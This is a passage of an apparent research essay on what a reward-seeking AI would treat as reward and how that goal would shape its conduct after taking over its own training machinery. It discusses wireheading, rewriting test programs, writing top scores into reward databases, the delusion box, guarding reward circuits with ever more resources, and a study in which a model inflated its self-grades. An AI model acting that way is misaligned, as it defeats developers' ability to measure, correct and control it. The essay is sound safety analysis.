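# What a reward-seeking AI would count as reward, and how that shapes its behavior after takeover

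## What does it mean for an AI to want reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores what it did, and a training program adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is the reward. A reward-seeking AI is one that has come to pursue the reward itself, regardless of what its developers hoped the reward would encourage.

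Saying that an AI wants reward leaves open which thing the reward is. A score passes through circuits, memory and formulas before it changes the AI, and an AI could in principle want any of these. While people run the training, their values rise and fall together, so the difference hardly shows. The difference would matter a good deal if the AI controlled the machinery. An AI with one version of the goal might need only a single computer and then have nothing further to do, while an AI with another version might have a use for every computer it could build.

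### How the training works

AI companies now train their language models heavily in this way. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual process. The model gets a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or searching documents. It makes an attempt, and a grader scores it. The grader is typically automatic, such as a set of tests or a second model with a marking scheme. The training program then uses the scores to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An episode is the stretch of actions that share one reward, though its exact boundaries are less clear than this definition suggests.

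A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. Suppose one receives a buggy program and twenty tests that a correct program would pass. It reads files, edits them, runs the code and submits a repair. Each of these steps is an action, and together they make up the episode. A test program scores the repair by the fraction of tests it passes, so passing 18 earns 0.9, and saves the score in a database field. The training program reads that field, computes a return from it, and uses the return to update the agent's weights. The reward process is this whole chain, from observing the agent's behavior to changing its weights.

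Scores of this kind are in real use. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the older all-or-nothing rule, under which passing 18 of 20 tests earns zero. Pass-rate scores give more varied feedback, but they did not make the trained models better at programming. In the main experiment, 40.9% of single attempts at new problems passed every test, against 40.6% under the all-or-nothing rule, and pass-rate scores did slightly worse in three further comparisons. Li, Liu and colleagues explain this partly by noting that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being right. A crude shortcut can pass many tests, while a nearly correct program can fail most of them because of one small mistake. So the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want even before anyone tampers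 with it.

The return for an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, often with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of the episode, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners set γ to 1 because they are optimizing the whole answer rather than individual words. Every action in the coding agent's episode then has a return of 0.9, the same as the score in the database. If γ were 0.99, an action a hundred steps before the end would have a return of only about 0.33. The return and the stored score are therefore different quantities, though they are equal under the usual settings.

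In a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and before the update the training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four attempts that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 have an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so they enter the update as +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the behavior in the first two more likely and the behavior in the last two less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the differences are zero and the weights don't change. This is true even if a grader gives every attempt a score of 1,000, so more reward doesn't always have more effect on the weights.

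### Wanting the score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a pattern in a model's processing that favors whatever actions the model expects to lead to a certain result. Describing a model as wanting something in this sense helps predict what it will do, but doesn't imply that it has an inner life or that some part of its network is built like a desire. The coding agent wants reward if it tends to switch actions whenever it comes to believe that a different one would bring more reward.

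A model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. For example, an agent that aims at working code and an agent that aims at a high score will often submit the same fix. The researchers call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Training does not necessarily produce such a model. They argue that coding is a natural place to look for one because tests make it clear what the grader checks and AI companies train heavily on code.

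A model can also want reward for different reasons. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares two employees who both work hard for good performance reviews, one because he values the reviews themselves and the other because they lead to a raise and eventually a nicer house. An AI like the second employee might have some other goal and seek reward because low scores would lead the training process to change that goal.

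Under supervision, an agent that values reward in itself looks like one that earns high scores only to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Once nobody can retrain it, the second agent loses its reason to care about the database, and its other goal decides what it does. Only the first still has a reason to care about the reward process. From here on, "reward-seeker" means only an AI that wants reward, or a close stand-in for it, for its own sake.

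### Wireheading and takeover

The coding agent could raise its score by writing better code or by manipulating the score directly. The second approach is called wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses the term for an AI that manipulates the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

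Wireheading can be treated as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed describe models that cheat by looking up a later version of the same code that already contains the answer. This is ordinary reward hacking, because the tests run as designed and the model's code really does pass them. If the agent instead altered the test program so that it always reported that every test had passed, or wrote a reward of 1.0 directly into the database, it would be wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a program computes the reward, and an agent that maximizes reward may have an incentive to change that program's code or output. Better tests help against ordinary reward hacking, but they don't stop an agent that can rewrite them.

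Africa and Ting also prove a short result about when wireheading maximizes reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some tampering action always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent could collect. One step of honest work followed by the best possible play yields at most r + γ/(1 − γ). This is lower by at least 1 − r, so an agent that maximizes reward always prefers to tamper. If a coding agent can get at most 0.9 honestly, it gains at least 0.1 per step by tampering. The proof assumes that the tampering action is available in every situation, works every time, and doesn't reduce later rewards. None of these assumptions is safe under competent supervision, but all of them are close to true for an AI that already runs the whole system.

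In the accompanying experiment, the small language model Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles and then graded itself. When its own grade served as the reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries was near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, quality reached about 0.20. This is wireheading in behavior, and it shows how readily training can lead to this shortcut, but it is weak evidence that the model wanted anything. Training strengthened the model's habit of giving itself high grades, and that habit would look the same in a model with no notion of reward.

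Takeover means that an AI has gained control that humans cannot reverse, including control of its own reward process. The coding agent would control the data center where it runs, including the machines and their power supply, the database, the test program and the training program. Nobody could switch it off, restore the old files or retrain it. Carlsmith draws a similar line between an AI that is still subject to human control and to changes in its goals and one that can escape both. He adds that an AI could cross the line while its developers still regard it as in training. Whether any AI will ever get that far is widely disputed, but this report assumes that one has and asks what a reward-seeker would do next.

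### Four things the coding agent might be after

Carlsmith observes that the parts of the reward process are so tightly correlated during training that doing well on one means doing well on the rest. But reward-seekers that care about different parts might behave very differently in new situations. For example, one might manipulate sensor readings while another alters numbers in a database. The coding example has four main candidates for the part a reward-seeker cares about.

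| What the agent wants | Where it is in the example | What the agent would do if it owned the data center |
|---|---|---|
| A physical signal | The voltages or charges that carry the score through the hardware | It would hold those circuits in the state that stands for the top score. |
| A stored value | The field in the database | It would write the top score into the field and protect the machine that holds it. |
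| A high return on its episode | The figure that the training program computes from the field | It would feed the top reward into that computation for as long as its episode lasts. |
| The number itself, as large as possible | No particular place | It would replace the 0-to-1 scale with one that has no top and keep adding memory to hold the digits. |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a case in which two such goals lead to different behavior even without a takeover. Suppose the agent finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used in the training update, while the tests still fail and the logged score stays low. An agent that cares about the reward used in the update would exploit the bug, but one that cares about the logged score would gain nothing from doing so.

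These four goals are idealized. Redwood Research expects the motives of real systems to be blurrier and more mixed, and doubts that a concept like reward applies cleanly once an AI controls the whole process. That doubt is reasonable, and such an AI may end up wanting something that none of the four describes. The pure cases are still useful to work through because a mixed goal is hard to reason about without first understanding its parts.

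### When the agent has enough

A goal saturates when the AI reaches a state that satisfies the goal at least as well as any other state it could bring about. Saturation differs from satiation, which is a proposal for handling AIs before any takeover. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources, as long as nobody has caught it behaving dangerously, so that it has less reason to work against them. An AI can be satiated in this sense, with little left to gain, and still have a goal that never saturates.

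A reward goal can grow in three ways.

- **Level.** Is a reward of 2 better than a reward of 1? The coding agent's score stops at 1 because it is a share of tests, but an agent in charge of the test program can change the formula. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, contains a small grid world in which one tile lets the agent replace its reward signal with the largest number its programmers considered feasible in the JavaScript language, about 10¹⁶. The task has no bearing on that ceiling, which comes from the way the language stores whole numbers. A different format would move it.
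- **Duration.** Is a reward of 1 that lasts a thousand years better than one that lasts a second? If so, the agent needs electricity, spare parts and protection against anything that might interrupt it.
- **Copies.** Is a 1 in two databases better than a 1 in one? If so, every additional machine is worth having.

The answers affect how dangerous a reward-seeker would be. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts the classic schemer, an AI whose goals require control over the whole world's resources, with fitness-seekers, its term for AIs that want whatever gets their behavior selected, including reward. It suggests that many fitness-seekers could be satisfied with modest or even trivial resources. That is plausible for a coding agent that wants one field to read 1.0 until its episode ends, since the answer to all three questions is no for that agent. It is less plausible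 for an agent that wants the field to read 1.0 forever, because that agent has to think about who or what might someday change it.

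## Why do the rewards an AI receives leave open what it wants?

The record of what earned the coding agent reward doesn't settle what it wants, because an agent that wants certain circuits in a certain state would have collected the same scores as one that wants a certain figure in a database. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) build a general argument on this difficulty in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and conclude that it can never tell a message apart from what the message is about.

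Suppose developers send an agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that they wanted whatever state of the world came before the reward, or that what satisfied them was sending the reward. No observation can refute this second conclusion, because someone sent every reward the agent has ever received. An agent that acts on the second conclusion has a reason to take control of sending the rewards.

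### The box and the camera

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 rating how good the world is. The box is always right, so the usual worry about badly chosen rewards doesn't arise. A camera points at the display. The agent receives the number in the camera's picture as its reward and picks actions to make that reward larger.

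After a while, the agent can explain its long history of rewards in two ways. Reward could equal the number on the box or the number in the picture. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the first places reward farther from the agent's own computation. An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, since that is the only way to raise the number on the box. An agent that believes the proximal model could do equally well with a picture of a card that has a 1 written on it.

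Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why more experience of the same kind doesn't help:

P(box | record) / P(camera | record) = [P(record | box) / P(record | camera)] × [P(box) / P(camera)]

The left side is how many times likelier the box model is than the camera model after the agent sees the record. It depends on how well each model predicted the record and how plausible each was at the start. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward exactly, so the fraction in the first bracket is 1. An agent that initially thought the box model was three times as likely as the camera model will still think so after a million rewards.

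The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.8, the agent receives 0.8, which refutes the box model. The test can only favor the camera model, because the agent receives whatever number is in the picture. The same reasoning applies further along the chain from the camera to the agent. Cohen mentions models on which reward is the number that travels down a wire from the camera, or the value in a memory cell. Interfering at one link can refute only the models that place reward before that link, so tests can only move the agent's idea of reward closer to its own hardware. Once the agent has settled on the camera, Cohen and Hutter expect it to guard the camera with all the energy it can get.

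### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen accepts that each could fail. Two of them are that some way of taking over probably exists and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat weaker opponents who tried to stop it. These two affect whether a takeover would succeed, but not what can be learned from the rewards. The ambiguity and the test depend on the other four.

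One assumption is that the agent guesses at least as well as a person where its reward comes from. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to work out what scores points. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adds that people easily see how tampering would raise reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced system could not see it too.

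The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which means running a test when it expects to gain more from the answer than it gives up by testing. An agent that thinks one model is a billion times more likely than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, has no reason to check. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. A related assumption is that the agent gives up little by testing. This fails for an agent with a very short horizon, because any experiment uses up much of the time it cares about.

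The most disputable assumption is that the agent doesn't start out strongly favoring the distal model. Cohen thinks a chess program would favor it, however advanced the program became, because "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game, and reward comes when that computer records a win for me." The program would never use a move to find out which is true. But the complicated idea adds little complexity for an agent whose work already requires a detailed picture of cameras and computers. A coding agent knows a great deal about test programs and databases, so the chess exception probably doesn't apply to it.

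In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the assumption that a trained agent aims at reward. Turner describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever processing led up to it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its habits of spotting and lifting trash, even if the robot never thinks about reward. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward.

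Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that part of this dispute is verbal. Someone who says a program just wants to win at chess and someone who says it is convinced that reward comes from winning are describing the same program. Cohen's more substantial point was that an agent that meets new tasks has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should do, and it could then interfere with that observation. For instance, a chat assistant whose learned goal is to hear its user's praise could tamper with the microphone.

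Turner is right that nothing forces a language model to think about reward. The coding agent's score goes to the training program and never appears in anything the agent reads, so the agent can't run the paper test as Cohen's agent can. But its goal is still ambiguous, in a different way. Cohen's agent weighs several hypotheses about its goal, whereas training a language model could produce any of several agents with different goals, and we can't tell from the rewards which one it has produced. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals consistent with the training rewards, and assumes that the trained agent ends up with one of them. For the coding agent, that set includes all four reward goals and may include wanting working code.

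### Ten episodes that fit four goals

Suppose the coding agent goes through ten episodes of twenty tests each and scores between 0.50 and 0.90. Each time, the circuits carry the score, the database stores it unchanged, and the training program computes a return equal to it. Agents that want the physical signal, the stored value, the return, or the largest possible number would all rank the episodes in the same order and have the same reason to pass more tests. The episodes don't distinguish the fourth agent from the others because no score went above 1, so the record doesn't show whether a 2 would have been better. An observer who gave each of these four goals a probability of one quarter before the episodes should still do so afterward.

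In the eleventh episode the agent again passes 18 tests. The circuits carry 0.9, but a fault moves the decimal point and the database stores 9.0. The training program treats any score above 1 as an error and counts it as 0.

| What the agent wants | Episode 10 | Episode 11 | How the agent would rank episode 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical signal | 0.9 | 0.9 | As good as episode 10 |
| The stored value, with 1 as the top mark | 0.9 | 9.0 | Full marks, with nothing left to gain |
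| A high return | 0.9 | 0 | The worst of the eleven |
| The number itself, as large as possible | 0.9 | 9.0 | Ten times better than episode 10, though 90 would be better still |

Because the fault was an accident, the agent's behavior in episode 11 still reveals nothing about its goal. Its behavior would give evidence of its goal if it learned to cause the fault, say by adding a stray character to its submission. An agent that wants the signal would ignore the trick, and one that wants a high return would avoid it. One that wants the stored value would use the trick in every episode. One that wants the largest number would also use it, and would look for a way to add more digits.

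Training would now begin to separate the agents, because it changes the weights according to the return, and the two agents that use the trick get a return of 0. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about log files. An agent that wants a high number in the logs does well in training if its best option is to pass more tests, since that also raises the reward in the update. If it can edit the logs, it can get the high number without raising that reward. But if the trick first becomes available after takeover, no update follows, and the agent does whatever best serves its goal.

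### Which reward, exactly?

The four goals differ mainly in where the reward is. Carlsmith also draws three distinctions, which he admits are somewhat hazy, among reward-seekers. Any of the four goals could fall on either side of each distinction.

An AI might want the reward it actually gets, or it might want conditional reward, the reward it would get if its episode were evaluated. Suppose the developers grade only some of the coding agent's episodes, and the rest earn no reward. A routine repair would score 0.9 but has a 10% chance of being graded, while an unusual repair would score 0.6 and has a 50% chance. An agent that wants actual reward expects 0.09 from the routine repair and 0.30 from the unusual one, so it chooses the unusual repair. An agent that wants conditional reward compares 0.9 with 0.6 and chooses the routine repair. Carlsmith notes that if training penalizes giving up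 score for a better chance of evaluation, goals that lead to such choices become less likely.

Redwood Research separately asks whether an AI acts on the possibility that it is in training, no matter how strong the evidence that it isn't. An AI that does so might behave after takeover as though someone would still grade it.

An AI's rewards also leave open whether it wants reward from one fixed process or from whatever process is in use. Suppose the coding agent trained in 2023, and in 2024 the developers added a check on how readable its code is. An agent attached to the 2023 process would keep writing code for the old tests, while one attached to the process in use would start writing readable code and would have a reason to predict the next change and perhaps to influence it. Carlsmith thinks the fixed version is less likely, because an AI that kept serving the 2023 process through 2024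 would lose reward, and training would push it away from that goal. If the agent controlled the data center, it could install a grader that gives full marks to everything, but it would gain from this only if its goal followed the process in use.

Carlsmith's last distinction is between a concrete reward process and a "platonic" one. An AI with a concrete goal cares about the output of a physical process, while an AI with a platonic goal cares about the result of something more abstract, such as what a hypothetical panel of evaluators would think of its work. An AI that cares about the fixed 2023 process also has a platonic goal, because it cares what score that process would have given in 2024, even though nobody will run it then.

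Seizing the machinery does much less for an AI of this second kind. Suppose the coding agent has passed 18 of 20 tests and now rewrites the test program so that it always reports 20. The concrete score goes from 0.9 to 1, but the platonic score stays at 0.9, because the original tests would still find the same two failures. The agent can raise the platonic score only by fixing the code, so it has no direct reason to tamper. Carlsmith thinks such an AI could still seek power for other reasons, such as getting more computers to write better code or to work out in detail what the hypothetical evaluators would approve of, or stopping people from interrupting. Cohen similarly allows that an agent that fully believes the distal model might seize power to make sure that the world really does go well.

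### What can break the tie

When every goal predicts the reward record equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. For a neural network, the starting probabilities depend on whatever makes training more likely to arrive at one goal than another. *The behavioral selection model* lists influences such as what the model learned earlier from imitating human text and how compactly its weights can represent a goal. It also suggests that developers might make the goal they intend more likely by describing it prominently in training.

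Cohen suggests that developers could shift the starting odds in the box example toward the distal model by putting paper in front of the camera themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count." The agent could still believe that reward equals the number in the picture, as the proximal model says, but it would have to add an exception for when someone presses the button, which the distal model doesn't need. Enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model so cumbersome that the agent never considers it, though Cohen presents this as an idea for others to investigate.

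The tie can also break if the AI happens to try tampering. Turner concedes that an AI that presses its own reward button while exploring early in training will become more likely to press it again. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. Mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning finds the behavior with the highest reward don't apply to real agents, because they require trying every available action at least once, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current models probably finish training without ever attempting some exploits that would have earned reward. A penalty for an early, clumsy attempt could also make a model less likely to try a subtler version that would have worked.

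Even successful tampering would only partly reveal what an AI wants. Suppose that during training the coding agent finds it can write to the database field before the training program reads it. If it wants the physical signal, it has no reason to do so. If it wants the largest number, it writes 9.0, fails the error check and gets nothing. If it wants the stored value or a high return, it writes 1.0, and the update strengthens the habit equally in both cases. Training can separate those two only if it includes an episode in which the field and the return differ. Otherwise, which one the agent more likely wants depends on the starting odds.

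## What would an AI do after takeover if it wants a physical signal?

Suppose the coding agent came out of training wanting the electrical signal that carries its score, and it now runs the data center. It could almost immediately put the circuit into the state that represents a perfect score. Its behavior after that would depend on details of its goal that training did not need to determine.

A physical signal here means an event at a particular place, such as a current on a wire, a button press or a sensor reading, and an AI could want any one of these. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an AI that gets a reward when it puts an apricot on a plate. An advanced AI could change the relation between the reward button and what it perceives, or take control of the channel that delivers the reward. Controlling the channel is enough for an AI that wants the perception, but an AI that wants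 the button down still has to press it.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) analyzes an idealized learner that has unlimited computing power and can control its own inputs. At each step, the agent acts on the world and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. A device called the delusion box sits between the world and the agent. Along with each action, the agent sends the box a program to run on whatever the world sends back. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can substitute one that replaces every reward with a 1.

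Nobody tells the agent that the box exists, so it has to find out by exploring. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being there, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

because Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work would earn a perfect reward if there were no box. The first quantity is larger once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 starts using the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 by the time it is 91% sure. Better honest work delays the switch, but any average below 1 eventually loses, since exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary. Africa and Ting reach the same result for an agent that already knows its tampering will work.

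Ring and Orseau compare this reinforcement learner with three other agents that differ from it only in what they value and how far ahead they look. A goal-seeking agent wants to observe as soon as possible that it has reached some goal, so it programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show perfectly predictable observations.

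Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, might try the box but would not keep using it. This agent wants to rule out as many explanations of its world as possible, and an observation helps only if the agent could not have predicted it. The agent chooses what the box shows it, so once it knows that its world contains a box, it can learn more only from the world behind the box. Their argument is for an idealized agent that foresees exactly what its actions will lead to, but they expect an agent that has to learn to end up doing the same.

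"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. That seems doubtful for an AI that has taken over. A reinforcement learner can get everything it wants from the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs. A knowledge-seeker can't, so it still has a use for the rest of the world.

### Hibbard's reply

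Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments are formal in style but not complete proofs. His main reply was that the agents that use the box all compute value from their observations, so they gain by changing the observations. He proposed a utility function (the rule that scores outcomes for the agent) with two steps. The agent first builds a model of the world from everything it has done and seen, then scores the state of the world that the model describes. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is satisfied because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Faking the sight of happy dogs would make his model worse without helping the dogs.

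He worked through a very small example to show that such an agent leaves the box alone. Three on-off variables follow a repeating pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them goes the wrong way. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also use the box to see whatever it likes instead of the two real variables, but then it stops noticing the exceptions. After 69 steps the chance that none has occurred is only about one half, so its guesses keep getting worse. Because the agent expects to score fewer points this way, it keeps looking at the real variables.

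Hibbard acknowledged that two examples are not a general proof. Designers also have to describe what they care about, such as a particular person's health, so that the agent can match the description to something in its learned model, and the match can fail. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy still considered wireheading unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what to value, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to shortcut the reward sensor.

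Hibbard's reply doesn't help if the agent wants a circuit to be in a certain state, because an accurate model of the data center would include that circuit. Suppose the coding agent scores the world by whether the circuit really is in its top state. Faking its own readings would leave the circuit unchanged, so the agent would set the real circuit to that state instead. A utility function over a model of the world prevents self-delusion, but whether it prevents wireheading depends on which part of the model the agent cares about.

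An example in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025), illustrates the same distinction. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button. The button could be made of Play-Doh, and the goal would still apply even if the AI could never find out that someone had pressed it. This AI cares about an event, whereas Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner cares about its own input.

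### The rats

The biological precedent for both is Olds and Milner's (1954) work on rats with electrodes in their brains, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. They discovered by accident that rats would seek out the stimulation. Olds recalled, in an account reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, that the team had planned to study a part of the brain that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the experimenters put a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. Olds noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last one. Later experiments let rats press a lever to stimulate themselves. Some pressed it for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's textbook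 figure *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat experiments, since in both an action raises the reward the subject receives. The experiments are good evidence that a learner will take such a shortcut when it finds one, but for at least three reasons they are poor evidence of what a capable planner would do next.

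A rat has to keep pressing because each press gives it only one brief pulse, and at more than one press a second it has no time for anything else. Ring and Orseau's agent writes one short program and can then use its abilities in other ways. They compare its behavior with human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world, because its program changes only the reward. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do blind themselves, which in that respect makes them more like human users. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the work by Cohen and colleagues, makes a similar comparison with heroin and also finds no reason to expect the agent's thinking to suffer.

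The rat also depended on people for the electrode, the current and the cage, and did not know that any of them needed protecting. After a takeover, the AI would control the equipment and understand how it could fail.

Finally, animals have other needs. According to Byrnes, addicts often wish they didn't want the drug because they have many other drives that compete with it. He suggests that developers who wanted an AI to work for button presses would first have to remove its other motivations, which would leave nothing to pull it away from the button.

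### One wire or any wire

Whether a reward goal can grow depends on whether the AI wants a higher level of reward, a longer duration or more copies. The level of a physical signal has a maximum. A digital circuit reads any voltage above a threshold as a 1, so raising the voltage further adds nothing, and raising it far enough destroys the chip. Reward in Ring and Orseau's model also has a maximum of 1.

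It is less clear how long the coding agent would want the signal to last. If it wants the circuit to reach its top state once, it can achieve that on its first day in control. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, by contrast, adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. This window keeps moving forward, so the learner always has more steps to secure. Training would not have distinguished these goals, because every score the coding agent received was a brief event.

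Whether the agent has reason to build copies of its reward circuit depends on whether it wants one particular circuit or any circuit of the same kind. After takeover, an agent that cares only about the circuit that carried its scores in training would set that circuit to the value it wants and have no reason to build another, though spare power supplies would still be useful. If it cares about that very piece of metal, it can't replace the metal when it corrodes, and can only slow the decay by keeping it cool and dry. Maintenance is much easier if a repaired circuit still counts as the same one.

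This agent would care about its own survival only because the circuit needs a guard. If it concluded that a sealed battery and some simple machinery would do the job more reliably, it could switch itself off without losing anything. An agent that wants its own input to read 1 can't do this, because without the agent there is no input. Ring and Orseau analyze a special case in which the world can replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to give zero. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original program is intact, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

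An agent that wants as many circuits of this kind as possible in the top state would start building more of them. Byrnes thinks an AI that wants a reward button pressed might have a robot press it, or might make more buttons, each connected back to the AI. He stresses that this is hard to predict because it depends on how a learned preference extends to situations unlike those in training. For example, the coding agent never had to choose between one score line and two.

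The resources needed would also depend on which circuits count. If any loop of wire at the right voltage counts, the agent needs only metal and batteries. If a circuit counts only when it delivers reward to a running AI, each new one needs a computer running a copy of the agent, which takes far more resources. In both versions, the agent would always want another circuit. An agent that wanted at least one such circuit somewhere would be much more like the agent with a single wire, though it would want spares in case one failed.

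Bostrom also suggested a kind of reward that an AI could not make for itself. Before building the AI, the developers would generate secret sequences of numbers. They would give the AI a final goal of receiving these sequences and hand them over one at a time. If it tried to seize the remaining sequences, they would destroy them. This AI would gain nothing by setting wires to any state. Byrnes thinks this is only marginally better than a button on the wall.

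### How much protection is enough?

An agent that cares only about the signal on a single wire may still want a lot of resources. Cohen told the University of Oxford that an agent focused on its sensors "can always use more energy to make an ever-more-secure fortress" for them, and always will, because it maximizes expected future reward. According to an article in The Conversation, the agent's aim is to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 "forevermore."

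Bostrom made the argument earlier, in *Superintelligence*, where he rejected the idea that a wireheaded AI would harmlessly lose interest in the outside world. The AI might need very little of its capacity to hold the signal at its maximum. It could use the rest to make the signal larger or longer-lasting, or to reduce the risk of interruption. One more backup system would always help a little, and if the AI ran out of ideas, it could build more computers to look for dangers it had missed. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. John Danaher, who summarized the argument for IEET, describes it as building a disproportionately large infrastructure to serve a simple goal.

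If the signal has a maximum, the agent can gain only by making it last and by becoming more certain that it will. Suppose one unit of resources gives a 99% chance that a wire stays on for the whole period the agent cares about, and each doubling of the resources spent guarding it halves the chance of failure. A second unit then raises the chance only to 99.5%. An agent that wants many wires can instead spend every unit on another wire.

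| Resources | Chance that the single wire stays on | Expected number of wires on, if the agent builds more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 99% | 0.99 |
| 2 units | 99.5% | 1.98 |
| 4 units | 99.75% | 3.96 |
| 8 units | 99.875% | 7.92 |

The agent with many wires gets twice as much from each doubling, while the agent with one wire can never gain more than one percentage point in total, however many units it uses. If the agent with one wire cares about nothing else, it will still prefer eight units to four, and Cohen's claim relies on this. A small competing preference would change the result. If the agent doubled its units only when that added at least a tenth of a percentage point, it would stop at eight.

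How long the agent wants the signal to last also matters. If it wants the wire on only until noon today, nothing it builds can help after noon, and it can build only so much before then. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, makes the general point that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. So an agent that wanted the signal only briefly would have little use for a fortress, even if it wanted the signal at full strength.

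Bostrom argues that an AI that wants to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on counting them indefinitely. Similarly, an agent that wants its wire to reach the top state at least once, at any time, could always doubt that this had happened and do it again. If the wire has to reach that state by noon, the agent loses this reason to continue after noon, because it can no longer correct a failure. Danaher was unsure what to make of Bostrom's argument as a whole, since it is hard to know how seriously to take such remote possibilities when the agent is a superintelligence. Bostrom allows that some reinforcement learners might safely incapacitate themselves on discovering the shortcut, but he would not want to rely on it.

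## What would it do if it wants the value stored in a particular place?

Suppose instead that the coding agent wants the database field that held its score to contain a high number. This is easier to maintain than a voltage on a wire, because a disk keeps its contents with the power off and a backup can restore a damaged value exactly. The field has a highest possible value, and an agent in charge of the data center can write that value in one step. Its next move depends on whether it would prefer a bigger field that could hold a higher number.

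### Where the numbers stop

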